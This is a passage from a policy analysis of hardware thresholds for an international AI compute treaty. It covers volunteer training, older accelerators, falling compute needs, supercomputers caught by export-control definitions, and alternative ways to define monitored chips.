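Getting people to contribute their hardware is difficult. During the Pluralis run, 612 different internet addresses asked to join and only 208 got in, mostly because Pluralis had capped the number. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was far larger. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which Epoch AI says is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, the scale of GPT-4's training. Its jobs needed very little communication between machines, so a training run on the same hardware would achieve less. Epoch AI expects training over the internet to grow quickly but not to reach the frontier this decade.

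Some gaming cards are already in server rooms. The volunteer machines in the Pluralis run had a median of 504 GB of main memory, several times what a good gaming PC has. Pluralis required at least 80 GB, which kept out most home computers, but a median so far above that minimum suggests that many of the cards were in rented or privately owned servers. The sample is too small and selective to estimate what share of all gaming cards are in servers.

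Older accelerators are fewer, but many are already grouped in large machines. Summit, an American government supercomputer that closed in 2024, had 27,648 V100s, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 3,500 H100s. Running at a quarter of that peak, a similar machine could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four and a half months. A V100 uses more than three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same arithmetic, so most commercial owners will eventually retire theirs. This inefficiency also makes second-hand V100s cheap, and a buyer who wanted to avoid attention might accept the higher electricity bill.

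### Falling computing needs

Scher and Thiergart take their rate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023, so their estimate may not hold for newer methods that rely on reinforcement learning.

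Over two years the uncertainty grows considerably. A model that takes 6,700 H20s to train today would need:

| Halving time | H20s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3,700 | 2,000 |
| 8 months | 2,400 | 840 |
| 5 months | 1,300 | 240 |

A fleet of 240 H20s fits in 30 servers. Inspectors can rightly ignore a room of that size today, but it could need inspection in 2028 even if the owner changes nothing in it.

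DeepSeek-V3 came out more than two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and did better on most standard tests, with about a sixth of the computing. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, matching GPT-4 by then would have taken slightly less.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together with the threefold gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given ability by nearly three-quarters a year. They also point out that owners of large data centres benefit from the same advances and will probably still have the most capable models. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the largest sites if the treaty is meant to address the danger of someone being ahead of everyone else, but they will have to watch more and more sites if the danger is a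 fixed ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

### Covered chips doing other work

False inclusions are easiest to see in scientific computing. Frontier, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory, uses 37,632 AMD MI250X accelerators to run simulations in physics, chemistry and climate science. Each accelerator has a TPP of about 6,100, so their combined TPP equals that of roughly 14,600 H100s. The MI250X has nearly the same TPP at 64 bits, which scientists often use, as at 16 bits. 3A090 would therefore cover the chip even if AMD removed the shorter formats.

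But a scientific computer can still train AI. *X-MoE* (2025) describes software that makes machines such as Frontier better at this, and reports training a model with 545 billion weights on 1,024 AMD GPUs. In Switzerland, the national weather service runs its forecasts on part of Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 chips of the H100's generation. Swiss universities used other parts of it to train a language model called Apertus. To tell whether such a machine is training AI, inspectors would have to look at the jobs it runs, and supercomputing centres usually keep detailed records of those.

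Graphics work is a clearer case. Film studios and engineering firms use cards such as the L40S to render images. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, so a studio machine room with 44 of these cards would be subject to monitoring. Recommender systems are another example, and BIS exempted them by use in its November 2026 rule.

These mistakes involve little computing power. Frontier amounts to less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and ten machines like it would come to less than 1%. Recommender systems probably account for much more, because large internet companies run them on the same fleets as their other models. False inclusions could still outnumber real AI sites under a low limit, since studios, universities and hospitals with a few dozen covered cards are far more common than laboratories that train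 large models.

### Other ways to draw the line

One alternative to testing each chip is to add up the capacity of every processor in a data centre, as President Biden's 2023 order did within each cluster. Another is to classify chips by their memory. The table applies these ideas to five groups of processors, with a capacity limit of 15.8 million TPP (equivalent to 1,000 H100s) and a bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s per chip, as in the 2025 letters. The last column uses the Institute for Progress's proposal to control data-centre AI chips packaged with memory that would need a licence if exported on its own.

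| Hardware | 3A090 | Capacity of all processors | Memory bandwidth | Packaged HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 RTX 5090 Ds | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| 7,000 H20s | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| 8,000 V100s | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| 18,000 AMD EPYC 9965 CPUs | left out | caught | left out | left out |
| Frontier's MI250Xs | caught | caught | caught | caught |

A capacity limit set at the peak arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s would cover every fleet that reaches it, including fleets of chips designed to stay below the current thresholds. It would not cover the 840 H20s that can generate text as fast as 1,000 H100s for a few users at a time, because their combined TPP is only about 2 million. It would also apply to ordinary server CPUs, but reaching it would take 18,000 of the fastest, which need about 9 megawatts, and few companies have that many in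 one place. If the limit were 16 H100s, about 290 such CPUs would exceed it, and a mid-sized bank may well have that many. A compromise would be to count only processors with a TPP of at least 1,600, which would exclude the EPYC but keep the V100, the H20 and the 5090 D. Owners could then use smaller gaming cards, but they would need many more of them.

Memory-based definitions close the gap for inference. But a bandwidth limit needs an exemption for gaming cards, and that exemption would let the 5090 D out again. The HBM test needs no such exemption, because gaming cards use a different type of memory. However, Nvidia already makes a data-centre card without HBM, the RTX Pro 6000D, which the test would miss. Neither test would cover chips that keep the whole model in memory on the die, though the ones on sale so far are fast enough to fall under 3A090 anyway.

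None of these definitions exempts the Frontier supercomputer or a weather service's computers. Their chips can do AI work, so only evidence of how they are used could justify exempting them.

Lowering the limits on a schedule would account for AI work needing less computing power as algorithms improve. The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to update its controls regularly and proposed a technical team in government to forecast which chips would matter and advise on the parameters. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a treaty limit of 1,000 H100s would have to fall to about 350 after one year and 125 after two. If the treaty included a schedule, the parties would not have to negotiate each reduction. The confidence interval for the two-year limit runs from 36 to 300 H100s, so the scheduled rate might be wrong and the parties would need a way to correct it.

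A falling limit also creates practical problems. Sites that inspectors had excluded would come back under monitoring, and the inspectorate would need more staff every year. For export controls, a schedule would help sellers plan, but it would also let manufacturers and buyers rush to make and buy chips before each reduction. Chinese companies stocked up on H800s and HBM before BIS restricted them, and they could do the same before each announced date.
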